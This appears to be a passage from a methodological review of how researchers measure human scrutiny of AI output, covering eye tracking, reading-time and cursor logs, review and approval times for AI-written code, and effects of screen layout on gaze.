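If people spend less time checking but make just as many corrections, that could be an improvement. Suppose a shopper needs 3 seconds to find what changed in the cart and 2 seconds to judge whether it is right. A preview that cuts the search to 1 second reduces the total from 5 seconds to 3 without affecting the judgment. A researcher who measured scrutiny by total time would wrongly conclude that the shopper had become less careful.

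The same data could also fit worse checking. A shopper might confirm that the cart matches the preview without considering whether the assistant chose the right product. The researchers planted no errors, and they acknowledge that people may have overridden the assistant out of preference rather than to correct a mistake. The override rate therefore can't show whether people checked efficiently or superficially.

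When the assistant put a product in the cart instead of recommending one, shoppers finished about 26 seconds sooner and had three times the odds of overriding it. Shoppers who dislike a recommendation can choose something else, but once the product is in the cart, they have to reverse the assistant's choice.

### Changes that affected both looking and detection

| Experiment | Time or looking | Detection of errors | What else may have changed |
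|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Longer wait before the advice | People followed bad algorithms somewhat less | Trust in the algorithm, time to think |
| Buçinca and colleagues | Longer wait in one of three designs | Better | When people saw the advice, or whether they did |
| Rastogi and colleagues, first experiment | More time with the advice | Better for planted errors | Time pressure |
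| Rastogi and colleagues, second experiment | More time with the advice | About the same without the confidence label | What people inferred from getting extra time |
| Kamali and colleagues | Longer display | Better | How people planned their viewing |
| Han and colleagues | More looking | No clear change | Knowledge of where to look and what to look for |
| Balaskas and colleagues | Earlier first look, more time on the chat | Not measured | Knowledge of what the assistant would do and why |

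The experiment with AI images and the first student-prediction experiment are the best evidence that more time can improve detection. Both varied how much time people had, but didn't measure gaze. The two experiments that used an eye tracker changed what people knew as well as where they looked, and neither established that people caught more errors. So none of these studies isolates the effect of looking time on catching errors in AI advice.

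Researchers could isolate the effect of viewing time by showing everyone the same AI answers, some with planted errors, and randomly varying how long the source passage stays visible. An eye tracker would measure how much of that time people spent looking at the passage, which is the number missing from the calculation at the start of this section. Participants should not know the time limit in advance, because someone who expects only five seconds may skim from the first word.

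## Reading time logged without an eye tracker

Most companies that offer AI tools, and most researchers who run studies online, can't track people's eyes, so they rely on software logs of reading time, and sometimes of how far people scrolled and where the cursor was. These logs can cover millions of people, but each kind of record is incomplete.

| What the software records | What it can establish | What it misses |
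|---|---|---|
| Time from display to response | The most time the person can have spent reading after the output appeared | An absent user, or reading done before the clock started |
| Time each passage was on the screen | Which passages the person could have read | Which of the visible passages they looked at |
| Scroll position | Whether they reached the end | Whether they read anything on the way |
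| Cursor position | Where they pointed or clicked | Where they looked while the cursor was still |
| Switches to another tab or window | That they left the page | What they did there, and any use of a second device |

In *Is That Clear?* (2026), some participants answered clarifying questions from an AI system before it responded. Participants who got no questions spent an average of 80.7 seconds reviewing the response before they opened the evaluation form. Those who had answered questions spent less time, and *Is That Clear?* interprets this as lower engagement. But the questions may have made them think through their requirements and so do part of the work before timing began.

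People can also use a second window to have an AI system do the work. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) examines whether logs can reveal survey respondents who do this. One rule flagged everyone who switched tabs at least as often as there were open-ended questions. It was right 79.9% of the time, but its F1 score was 0.545 because it wrongly flagged many people and missed many others. Suspected AI users took longer to finish, with a median of 606.5 seconds compared with 372.0 for the others, but the difference was not statistically reliable. Someone who hands the work to an AI system can therefore look slow and careful in the log.

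### Cursor and scrolling as substitutes for gaze

In *User See, User Point* (2012), Huang, White and Buscher tested how well the cursor indicates where people are looking. They recorded the gaze and cursor positions of 36 people, who each did 32 web searches.

| Cursor behaviour | Share of time | Median distance from gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Still for at least a second | 58.8% | 233 pixels |
| Moving while the person examined the page | 32.9% | 167 pixels |
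| Following a line of text | 2.5% | 150 pixels |
| In the second before a click | 5.7% | 77 pixels |

The cursor was a fairly good guide to where people were looking just before a click, but they left it still most of the time. When it did move, it trailed the eye by an average of about 700 ms. One person left the cursor idle 29% of the time and another 79%, so using cursor movement to measure scrutiny would partly measure people's mouse habits.

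Huang and colleagues then predicted gaze from the cursor's position, how long it had been idle, the time since the page loaded and where the cursor went next. This reduced the root-mean-square error from 236.6 to 181.1 pixels. The vertical error was still 130 pixels, or about eight lines of text on their screen. That might be accurate enough to show whether someone was looking at the top or bottom of an AI answer, but not whether they looked at a particular sentence, such as one that gives the wrong year. The predictions also tended to stay near the middle of the screen, so part of the improvement may have come from avoiding large misses rather than following gaze more closely.

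Phones have no cursor, but their small screens narrow down what a person could be reading. Lagun, Hsieh and colleagues (2014), in *Towards Better Measurement of Attention and Satisfaction in Mobile Search*, compared gaze with the viewport, the part of a page visible on the screen. They had usable data from 24 people, whose phones showed three or four search results at a time. For each result they calculated

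weighted viewport time = Σᵥ tᵥcᵥeᵥ,

where tᵥ is how long the screen showed a particular view of the page, cᵥ is the share of the screen that the result filled, and eᵥ is the share of the result that was visible. A result that fills 40% of the screen and is fully visible for 10 seconds scores 4 seconds. If only half of it is visible and it fills 20% of the screen, it scores 1 second.

Weighted viewport time correlated at 0.57 with the time people spent looking at a result. The correlation rose to 0.69 when the researchers used each result's share of the total time, which removes differences in people's overall pace. Even then, viewport time accounted for only about half of the variation in gaze. Lagun and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.97, but they obtained it by sorting the data into ten groups and averaging within each. Averaging removes most of the individual variation, so the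 0.97 is weak evidence of how well a log can measure one person's reading.

Newer cursor models are more accurate. *AdSight* (Villaizán-Vallelado, Salvatori and colleagues, 2025) trained a neural network on cursor movements from 47 people choosing products on Google results pages. The network predicted how long people looked at each advertisement with a typical error of 1.69 seconds. An average adult reads about seven words in that time, so the error would be large for a single sentence but tolerable for a long passage.

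The network also predicted whether people had noticed a type of advertisement, with an average AUC of 0.81. Villaizán-Vallelado and colleagues counted an advertisement as noticed only if a cluster of fixations on it exceeded the median in both number and total duration. People in the "not noticed" group may therefore have looked at it briefly, so the model can't establish that someone never looked. The model may also do worse on AI answers. The shoppers had to click on the product they wanted, which brought the cursor to the content, whereas someone accepting an AI answer may only move the cursor to a button.

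### The shortest plausible reading time

Even a log that contains only two timestamps can rule out a full reading. The calculation is

minimum reading time = number of words / fastest plausible reading speed.

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) estimates that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Many people read faster than average, so a researcher who wants to avoid falsely accusing someone of not reading an answer should assume a much higher speed. The table shows how much of a 400-word answer someone could have read before accepting it.

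| Time before accepting | Words read at 238 a minute | Words read at 600 a minute | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 s | 32 | 80 | The person did not read the whole answer |
| 50 s | 198 | 500 | A full reading would have been unusually fast |
| 100 s | 397 | 1,000 | The person had time to read it, and may or may not have done so |

Reading a 400-word answer in 8 seconds would require a speed of 3,000 words a minute. If the answer contains one wrong word, equally likely to be anywhere, someone who reads only the first 32 words has an 8% chance of reaching it. 100 seconds is enough for a careful reading, but also for a phone call or four readings of the first paragraph.

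The same reasoning puts a lower limit on the share of a group that didn't read the whole answer. If 300 out of 1,000 people accept the answer in less than the minimum time, at least 30% of the group didn't read it all. The log doesn't show how many of the other 700 read all of it.

This test works only for acceptances. One error is enough to reject an answer, and a reader may find it in the first sentence, so a rejection after 8 seconds can still reflect good checking. Timing also has to start when the first words appear, because many chatbots display an answer gradually and people can read most of it before the last word arrives.

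Reading time gives only a rough estimate of how many words someone has read, even if they read attentively. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), a study of gaze and mouse movements on AI responses, found that people reached the end of short responses quickly and then reread text, so a given number of seconds could mean one slow reading or two quick ones. It also found that when two responses appeared side by side, people read the left one faster.

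### Rapid guessing on tests

Researchers who study educational tests have used time thresholds for years, because some students pick answers without reading the questions when the result doesn't matter to them. Wise and Kong (2005), in *Response Time Effort*, set a minimum time for each question and classified faster answers as rapid guesses. A student's score for effort is

response time effort = answers that took at least the minimum time / all answers.

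A student who spends long enough on 45 of 50 questions scores 0.90. The score depends heavily on the thresholds. A low threshold misses people who guess slowly, and a high one wrongly flags people who read fast or already know the answer. To illustrate this trade-off with AI output, suppose 1,000 people accept a 100-word answer and 200 of them haven't read it.

| Time before accepting | Read the answer | Did not read it |
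|---|---|---|
| Under 8 s | 5 | 120 |
| 8 to 20 s | 195 | 40 |
| Over 20 s | 600 | 40 |

With a threshold of 8 seconds, the researcher flags 125 people as not having read the answer. Of these, 120 hadn't read it, but the researcher misses 80 others who hadn't read it either. Raising the threshold to 20 seconds cuts the number missed to 40, but the researcher then flags 360 people, 200 of whom had read the answer.

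On a multiple-choice test, researchers can check a response-time threshold against accuracy. If answers given faster than the threshold are pure guesses, about 25% should be correct when each question has four options. Someone studying AI output could plant errors and compare how often people accept wrong and correct answers. If people who respond faster than the threshold accept both equally often, there is no sign that they are checking the answers.

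An eye tracker could catch some of the slow guessers. *Detecting Behavioral Randomness in Multiple-Choice Tests Through Gaze Dynamics* is a master's thesis by Amiri at the University of Pavia. Amiri recorded people's gaze while they answered 15 mathematics questions, and measured the time between their first steady look at an option and their response. If this time was too short, Amiri labelled the response random. A neural network predicted the labels with 76% accuracy.

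That figure doesn't measure how well the method detects guessing, because the network learned to reproduce labels that Amiri derived from gaze and timing. Amiri also set the cut-offs as percentiles of the times in each condition, so some responses would fall below them even if everyone was trying.

### Review speed and the errors people catch

Software engineering has some of the best evidence that slower checking goes with more detection. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of 371 and 246 programs. The developers had used the Personal Software Process, a method in which programmers review their own work and keep detailed records of their time and mistakes. Such records make it possible to estimate what a review missed:

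share of faults removed = faults found in review / (faults found in review + faults found later).

If a programmer finds six faults in review and four more turn up in testing, the review removed 60% of them. Kemerer and Paulk found that slower reviews removed a larger share of the faults, even after adjusting for the developers' ability. Code reviews at the recommended speed of 200 lines an hour or less removed more than half of the faults.

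Nobody assigned the programmers a speed, however, and finding faults can slow a review, just as noticing an error slows a reader. Someone who reads 200 lines in 40 minutes and then spends 20 minutes recording and fixing faults may be logged at 200 lines an hour instead of 300. Adjusting for ability doesn't remove this effect.

Workplace data usually lack a good count of the faults reviewers missed. CM Crossroads, a software trade site, published a 2006 case study of 2,500 code reviews by 50 developers at Cisco, who used a review tool from Smart Bear. The reviews covered 3.2 million lines, an average of 1,280 each. At 200 lines an hour, a review of that size would take more than six hours. A few very large changes probably raised the average, and anyone who reviewed one of those in an afternoon would have a very high recorded speed. Comparing fast and slow reviews therefore partly means comparing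 large changes with small ones.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments of AI outputs from 416 people, on tasks such as detecting deception by an AI system and checking facts. The software logged how long each person took over each item. Some people worked alone. Others saw three candidate answers from an AI system, or a series of smaller questions that the AI had already mostly answered.

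For each set of tasks, Shi and colleagues compared how much each kind of help changed median time and accuracy. Large increases in time did not consistently come with gains in accuracy. This result is weak evidence about careful reading, because the help itself added text to read and buttons to press. The researchers also can't confirm that they assigned people to conditions at random.

The comparison used accuracy on all items, which can hide what happens when the AI is wrong. On items that the AI got wrong on its own, the majority answer of three unaided people was right about 36% of the time. This fell to between 20% and 22% when people had either kind of help. The researchers did not report whether people who took longer on these items were more likely to resist the AI's mistake.

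Two examples from Shi and colleagues show how little a single time means. In the first, three people working alone took between 27 and 80 seconds to choose the better of two chatbot replies, and all chose the one the original user had preferred. Three others worked through the AI's smaller questions, took between 57 and 347 seconds, and all chose the other reply. In the second, people judged whether a chatbot had been deceptive. Three people working alone took 22 to 50 seconds and all answered correctly. Two of the three who saw the AI's candidate answers were wrong, and the two valid times from that group were 9 and 28 seconds. So people who had the AI's help made mistakes more slowly in the first example and probably faster in the second. Shi and colleagues picked both examples because the help had a large effect, so the examples aren't typical.

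In *Is That Clear?*, people who had answered clarifying questions spent about the same time reviewing a response whether or not it broke one of its constraints (p = 0.94). We would expect this if many of them missed the violation, since readers slow down mainly at errors they notice.

### Approval times for AI-written code and agent actions

AI coding agents submit much of their work as pull requests, proposed changes that a developer can review before merging them into a program. The hosting site records when someone opens and merges each one, which gives researchers timing data. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests written by five agents. The median time to a decision was under an hour for OpenAI's Codex, 9 hours for Devin and 13 hours for GitHub Copilot. The paper suggests reviewers put different amounts of effort into the three agents' code.

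The times can't establish that, because nobody is reading during most of a 13-hour wait, probably. The mean for Codex was about 19 hours, far above its median, so a minority of pull requests must have waited for days. To measure reading time, a researcher would need to know when the reviewer first opened the changes.

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a study of public projects on GitHub, the median time to merge was also lower for agents' code than for people's in every month. But early in the period, more than half of the agents' pull requests were merged without any review, so some of the merge times include no reviewing. By February 2026 the unreviewed share had fallen to about 12%, close to the share for human code.

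*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also reports that agents' pull requests were merged faster, though the difference was very small (an effect size of −0.146). It suggests that these pull requests may be narrower in scope and so quicker to assess. Pull requests from four of the five agents received more comments on average than human ones. If comments are a sign of attention, faster merging did not mean that reviewers were less attentive.

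Even a very short merge time is weaker evidence of skipped reading than a very short time spent on a chatbot answer. A developer may watch an agent write 300 lines, read them all in the editor, open the pull request and merge it 20 seconds later. A long time can also include little reading. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of a financial technology start-up, measured the time from opening to first approval, but notes that this includes time spent writing the code, because people open pull requests before they are ready for review. The researchers therefore asked the company's two engineers whether they read every changed line of the agents' code.

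Coding agents also ask permission to run commands or open files. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. A minimum reading time would flag few of these cases. A ten-word command takes about 2.5 seconds to read at average speed, so someone who approves it after three seconds could have read every word without considering what it would delete.

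A log of approval times leaves out actions that users approve automatically. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, turned on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often. The log would also miss these interruptions, which may be the best sign that the users were watching.

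## How visibility and screen layout change the measures

Even the looking time recorded by an eye tracker depends partly on screen layout. If a designer moves a source passage closer to the answer it supports, people may look at the source more often without caring any more about whether the answer is right.

### A model of what draws the eye

The SEEV model, developed by the psychologist Christopher Wickens, predicts where people look from four influences. Salience is how much something stands out, and effort is the work of moving the eyes to it. Expectancy, as Wickens defines it, is the expectation of finding new information there, and value is how much that information matters. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, give the formula

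P(AOI) = s × S − ef × EF + ex × EX + v × V,

where AOI is an area of interest. The capital letters describe the display and the task, and the small letters are weights for how strongly each influence guides the person's gaze.

Gore and colleagues built the model into a NASA simulation of pilots at work. They rate the salience of an event from 1, for a change that doesn't make the display brighter, to 4, for flashing. Effort is the angle between the current point of gaze and the area, divided by 90°. Expectancy and value range from 0 to 1.

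Suppose a programmer is looking at the cursor when an AI suggestion appears, either 2° away in the code or 25° away in a side panel. With invented ratings and all weights set to 1, the model gives these scores.

| Suggestion | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the cursor | 0 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.32 |
| In the side panel | 0 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.06 |
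| In the side panel, which changes as it appears | 1 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.06 |
| In the side panel, and checking matters more | 0 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.39 |

The scores can exceed 1, so they rank areas but aren't true probabilities. Moving the suggestion next to the cursor raises its score almost as much as making the programmer care more about checking. A researcher who sees only that gaze on the suggestion increased can't tell which change caused it. Salience and effort depend mostly on the interface, so dwell time can change even when the programmer's desire to check doesn't.

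The model predicts gaze well in cockpits. Wickens and Sebok report a correlation of 0.85 between its predictions and how pilots spread their attention in a realistic simulator of an automated Boeing 747. Layout also affects gaze outside the cockpit. *The Visual Environment and Attention in Decision Making* (2021), a meta-analysis of 122 effects on eye movements, found that visual factors such as salience, position and size affect gaze at least as much as cognitive factors such as preferences.

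### Size and text length

People look sooner, more often and for longer at larger things. *A review of the findings and theories on surface size effects* (Peschel and Orquin, 2013) reached this conclusion from 19 studies, most of them about printed advertisements. Attention increases by a smaller proportion than size does. In one early study, people looked at half-page advertisements for 74% as long as at full-page ones.

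This makes it hard to correct for size by dividing looking time by area. The half-page advertisements got 74% of the time with 50% of the space, so they got 48% more time per square centimetre. Someone who compared a short AI warning with a long explanation this way would probably conclude that readers had studied the warning more closely, even if the difference came only from size.

Text length has a similar effect. Suppose a person reads a 60-word answer for 12 seconds and a 150-word answer for 24 seconds. The long answer gets twice the total dwell time but less time per word (160 ms instead of 200 ms), so the person appears to have checked it more carefully by the first measure and less carefully by the second.

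A longer answer also changes the measures for everything else on the screen. If total viewing time rises from 18 to 30 seconds and the person still spends 6 seconds on the source, the source's share of the time falls from 33% to 20%. In the advertising studies, enlarging one element sometimes reduced looking at others, but Peschel and Orquin found that this varied from study to study.

In an experiment in Eisma's thesis, people saw photographs of a car with a message on it and decided whether they could cross the road. Longer messages led to more saccades (rapid eye movements) but did not make people worse at the task.

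### Position, highlighting and motion

People often work through a screen in order and stop when they have seen enough, so they spend less time on whatever they reach last. Position can matter even when two texts are both visible from the start. For example, readers went through the left of two AI responses faster than the right one.

The distance between objects changes the kind of eye movement people make. Eisma also had people judge whether two moving objects, like aircraft on a radar screen, would collide. When the paths met at a narrow angle, the objects were close together and people followed them smoothly. At wider angles, people mostly looked back and forth between an object and the point where the paths crossed. They judged collisions best at the narrowest angle, so a researcher who counted back-and-forth looks as careful comparison would have rated people as least careful in the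 condition where they were most accurate.

Position can also affect what people miss, though this depends on what they expect. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, combined 25 flight-simulator studies in which something unexpected happened, such as another aircraft on the runway. Pilots missed 39% of events shown inside the cockpit and 29% of those visible through the window. The difference was clear only after an earlier surprise in the same study, when pilots missed 41% of the events inside and 23% of those outside. For the first surprise, they missed 41% inside and 50% outside, rates that did not differ reliably.

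Colour and motion attract looks too, but the same highlight can attract more looks on one screen than on another. *Evaluating the contributions of top-down and bottom-up processing on eye movements* (2026), an experiment in which people looked at coloured turtles, found that how strongly the most conspicuous turtle drew people's first look depended on how many purple turtles surrounded it. According to *Modeling the control of attention in visual workspaces*, how likely people are to notice an alert also depends on how far it is from where they are looking, how similar its colour is to its surroundings, and how much else is moving.

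Chatbots often add words to an answer while the reader watches, and code editors often mark suggested changes in colour, like the highlighted labels in Khojah and colleagues' code review experiment.

### Suggestions in the text or at the side

People look at a suggestion inside the text they are working on in the course of their work, but they have to look away from the text to see a side panel. In Cho and Lim's experiment, students' gaze entered source cards above the answer more than twice as often as it entered a side panel, although total looking time was similar. Some of those entries may have happened because students' gaze crossed the cards on its way to something else.

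Code editors create a further problem when they put a suggestion at the cursor, because the programmer is often looking there before it appears. Suppose a fixation lasts 300 ms and the suggestion appears after the first 200 ms. Only the last 100 ms can have been spent looking at the suggestion, but software that assigns whole fixations to areas will count all 300 ms. The researcher has to count only the time after the suggestion appears. Even then, the programmer may still be thinking about the line they were writing.

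Side panels cause the opposite error. People can notice that a panel has changed without looking at it, decide to finish the current line first, and read the panel several seconds later. A long time to first fixation can therefore reflect good planning as well as neglect.

An overlay that summarises the evidence can also improve performance while reducing how much people look at the evidence. In another air traffic experiment by Eisma, some participants had a diagram to help them detect conflicts between aircraft. They spent a large part of their time looking at the diagram and less looking at other relevant parts of the screen, but they detected more conflicts than people without it, with about as many false alarms. The diagram contained much of what people needed, so looking less at the original information did not mean they were checking less well.

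### Scrolling and text behind a click

Scrolling changes which text appears at a given point on the screen, so gaze positions can't be matched to sentences unless the software also records the scroll position at each moment.

Scrolling can also confuse fixation detection. If someone keeps their eyes on one line while the page moves 360 pixels in a second, their eyes turn at roughly 10° per second on a typical desktop screen. This is well below the speed limits of 30° and 45° per second described earlier, so a velocity filter may register a single long fixation. Its average position will be 180 pixels from both where the line started and where it ended. The software should convert each sample to a position on the page before averaging.

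Long answers also push their sources off the screen. A reader then has to remember the claim while scrolling to the evidence, and will probably look back and forth between them less often than if both were visible.

Some researchers hide information until the participant clicks on it, as in the AutoCAMS experiments. Participants cannot read a hidden passage with their peripheral vision, and each click records which passage they opened, even when two are next to each other.

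But clicking makes checking slower. Suppose a person is willing to spend 30 seconds checking an answer with ten sources, and needs 3 seconds to read each one. With all the sources visible, they can check all ten. If each source takes an extra 2 seconds to click open, they can check only six. Their verification completeness falls from 100% to 60% although they are just as willing to check.

Hiding information can also change how people do a task. Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *How information availability interacts with visual attention during judgment and decision tasks*, compared gaze when product information stayed on the screen and when it was removed. People judging the products searched the display when all the information was available, but looked in a more focused way when some of it was gone. People choosing between products combined information more, and chose better,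 when the display showed enough information. A pattern of checking recorded with hidden sources may therefore not occur in a product that always shows them.

A weakness of displays that are always visible is that people can take in some information without fixating it, especially from large or moving items. Peschel and Orquin describe a model in which an object's effective size shrinks by 17% with each degree of distance from the point of gaze, to about 40% of its real size at 5°. At that distance, a reader might notice a large red "Unverified" label but could hardly check a sentence in small print.

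Mumaw and Billman (2023), in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, also point out that pilots can notice a rapid change in speed or altitude in their peripheral vision. They often then look straight at the instrument. The recording shows this look but not the glimpse that prompted it.

### In view but still missed

In the early experiments on monitoring automation, the automated task was at the edge of the screen and the manual tasks were in the middle. Participants may have missed failures simply because they were looking elsewhere. Singh and colleagues (1997), in *Automation-Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, tested this by moving the automated task to the centre. Twelve people without pilot training did two tasks by hand in a flight simulation while watching an automated system for failures.

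For six participants, the automation was always 87.5% reliable. For the other six, its reliability alternated between 87.5% and 56.25%. As in earlier studies with the display at the edge, people monitored poorly when reliability was constant but not when it varied. Placing the display in the center therefore didn't solve the problem, though with six people per group, the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

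In 1997, Duley and colleagues superimposed the automated task on the manual one, so participants had to look towards the automated display to do their manual work. They still missed failures, which suggests that the cause was at least partly a lack of attention rather than where they were looking.

Superimposing two displays doesn't quite make them equally easy to see, because one can clutter the other or compete with it for attention. Foyle, Dowell and Hooey (2001), in *Cognitive Tunneling in Head-Up Display (HUD) Superimposed Symbology*, studied displays that project flight information onto the pilot's view of the outside world. They describe an earlier finding that people were inefficient at processing the symbols and the scene together when the two were close. In the 25 simulator studies, pilots with such a display missed 36% of unexpected events outside the aircraft, and pilots without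 one missed 27%. The comparison combines studies with different events and pilots, so the display may not account for the whole difference.

People can also look at the right place without understanding what is there. Mumaw and Billman give figures from the simulator study by Sarter and colleagues mentioned earlier, in which 20 pilots flew a Boeing 747 whose autopilot was in a mode that would not begin the planned descent. Four pilots made sure it was in the right mode in time. Nine of the other 16 looked at the display showing the wrong mode but did nothing about it. They may not have taken in the mode's name, or may have read it correctly without knowing what the mode would do.

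Making the name larger might help with the first problem, but the second requires training or a display that shows the consequence. Mumaw and Billman recommend combining eye tracking with other evidence, such as what pilots do, what they say aloud, and how well they understand the system. A researcher can also hide the display for a moment and ask the pilot what value it showed. The same method would work for AI answers, by covering the text and asking the reader which year it gave.

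### Tracking error on a page of code

Even if layout had no effect on people, it would affect how accurately a tracker assigns their gaze to areas. A 27-inch widescreen monitor is about 59.8 cm wide. If it is 1,920 pixels across and the viewer sits 65 cm away, one degree of error corresponds to

65 cm × tan(1°) × 1,920 / 59.8 cm ≈ 36 pixels.

A line of code is typically about 20 pixels high, so a downward error of one degree would move a recorded fixation from line 10 to line 12. The reviewer would then seem to have inspected a line they never looked at.

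Good laboratory trackers have errors of about half a degree under the best conditions. Webcam trackers are much less accurate, but they let researchers test hundreds of people at home. Belopolsky and Perdreau (2026), in *How Well Does Webcam Eye Tracking Work "in the Wild"?*, tested Chiasm, a tracker from a company they co-founded, on 505 people. It was off by an average of 2.39 cm just after calibration and 3.77 cm after a three-minute game that encouraged people to move their heads. Part of the increase may have come from the targets, which pulsated in the first test and were static in the later ones. WebGazer, a widely used free tracker, was off by 4.51 cm in the first test.

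Psarra, Krassanakis and Kesidis tested a 2016 version of WebGazer on 20 people and found larger errors, averaging 13.6° with five calibration points and 10.3° with 18 (*Systematic Performance Evaluation of WebGazer Webcam-Based Eye Tracking*, 2026). Even the smaller error was about 7.6 cm on their screen, or a quarter of its width.

The table converts these errors to the example monitor, assuming that the angles would stay the same and that the participants in Belopolsky and Perdreau's study sat 60 cm away.

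| Tracker | Error | Pixels | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tracker, best conditions | 0.5° | 18 | 0.9 |
| Chiasm, just after calibration | 2.3° | 83 | 4 |
| Chiasm, after the game | 3.6° | 131 | 7 |
| WebGazer, tested by Belopolsky and Perdreau | 4.3° | 157 | 8 |
| WebGazer, best setting tested by Psarra and colleagues | 10.3° | 380 | 19 |

The accuracy of webcam eye tracking depends heavily on conditions. In *Webcam eye tracking close to laboratory standards*, another webcam system came within about half a degree of a laboratory tracker in a direct comparison. At home, people move, sit in poor light and wear glasses. Chiasm's error after the game was 4.95 cm for people with glasses and 3.73 cm for the rest, so a difference in measured gaze between two groups could arise partly because more people in one group wear glasses.

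Chiasm's estimates also tended to fall too close to the centre for targets near the edge of the screen. If the AI answer is in the middle and its sources are at the side, some looks at the sources will be counted as looks at the answer, making people seem less careful than they were.

Webcam trackers also sample slowly. *What Shapes Participant Data Quality?* (2026), a review of webcam studies, gives sampling rates of 12 to 30 hertz, so a 200 ms fixation produces only two to six samples. It concludes that the method is valid for large areas and long looks. Default settings can also distort the data. The RealEye platform's default filter, used in *Visual Harmony and Complexity Shape Subjective Judgments More than Detectable Overt Attention*, cuts short or splits any fixation longer than 400 ms, and these may be the fixations that occur when a passage is hard to understand.

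### Corrections and their limits

The most reliable way to control for layout is to keep it the same, as Sun and colleagues did for correct and incorrect advice. This is harder when layout is the subject of the study. An inline suggestion and a side panel necessarily differ in distance, and a researcher who makes them equally distant is no longer comparing the two designs. Texts with the same word count can also differ in difficulty.

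*Theory-based Models of Attention in Visual Workspaces* (Steelman and McCarley, 2017) proposes using models such as SEEV to narrow down possible layouts before building them. A researcher could also use the models' predictions to estimate how much gaze should differ between two screens because of layout alone. The estimate would depend on the models' weights, which come from other tasks or from guesses.

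If position can't be held constant, the researcher can counterbalance it by showing the AI answer on the left to half the participants and on the right to the other half. Suppose people spend 8 seconds on whatever is on the left and 6 seconds on whatever is on the right. Across both groups, the AI answer and the alternative each average 7 seconds, so position no longer favors either one. But averaging can also hide a real effect of layout on checking. If people spend 5 seconds on the source in one arrangement and 1 second in the other, the average of 3 seconds doesn't show that difference, so the researcher should also report the two arrangements separately.

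Time per word helps to compare texts of different lengths, but it makes short texts seem more closely read than they were, which is the opposite of the bias in total time. People need a few seconds to find an answer, decide and respond, however long the text is. In the example with 60 and 150 words, suppose these steps take 4 seconds each time. That leaves 8 seconds for reading 60 words and 20 seconds for reading 150, or 133 ms per word in both cases. The apparent drop from 200 to 160 ms per word then comes entirely from spreading the same 4 seconds over more words. It is better to model total time as a fixed part plus a part that grows with length, which requires answers of several lengths.

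Measuring gaze on the words that matter requires small areas of interest, which are the most affected by tracking error. Researchers often add a margin around each area so that slightly misplaced fixations still count. With a margin of 36 pixels above and below, the area for a 20-pixel line of code becomes 92 pixels high and overlaps with several of its neighbours, so a fixation in the overlap could belong to any of those lines.

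Margins therefore work only when there is empty space between areas. Researchers can create that space by doubling the line spacing, but then they are no longer testing a normal code editor. They can also mark whole blocks instead of single lines. If all fixations are recorded 36 pixels too low, a single line loses every fixation on it, while a ten-line block loses about 18%. However, marking blocks means researchers can't tell which line the reviewer examined.

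Researchers can correct statistically for eye tracker error when they pool studies. In their *Supplemental Appendix* (2021) to the meta-analysis of 122 effects, Orquin, Lahm and Stojić adjust each result for the eye tracker's accuracy and precision. This can correct a bias in the average effect, but it can't show which line a particular person was reading.

Finally, researchers can record the same people doing the task without AI, as in the experiments with radiologists, but it is hard to make the two screens comparable. If researchers leave the space for the AI answer empty in the baseline, participants have less to read and less to draw their attention away from the source. If researchers fill the space with other text, participants will read that instead.

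A change from the baseline can also have more than one explanation. People who look at a source for less time with AI may have checked it less, or the answer may have saved them some searching, as the preview may have done for the shoppers. To separate these explanations, the researcher can measure gaze on the decisive sentence alone, if it is far enough from the rest of the text for the tracker to distinguish looks at each.
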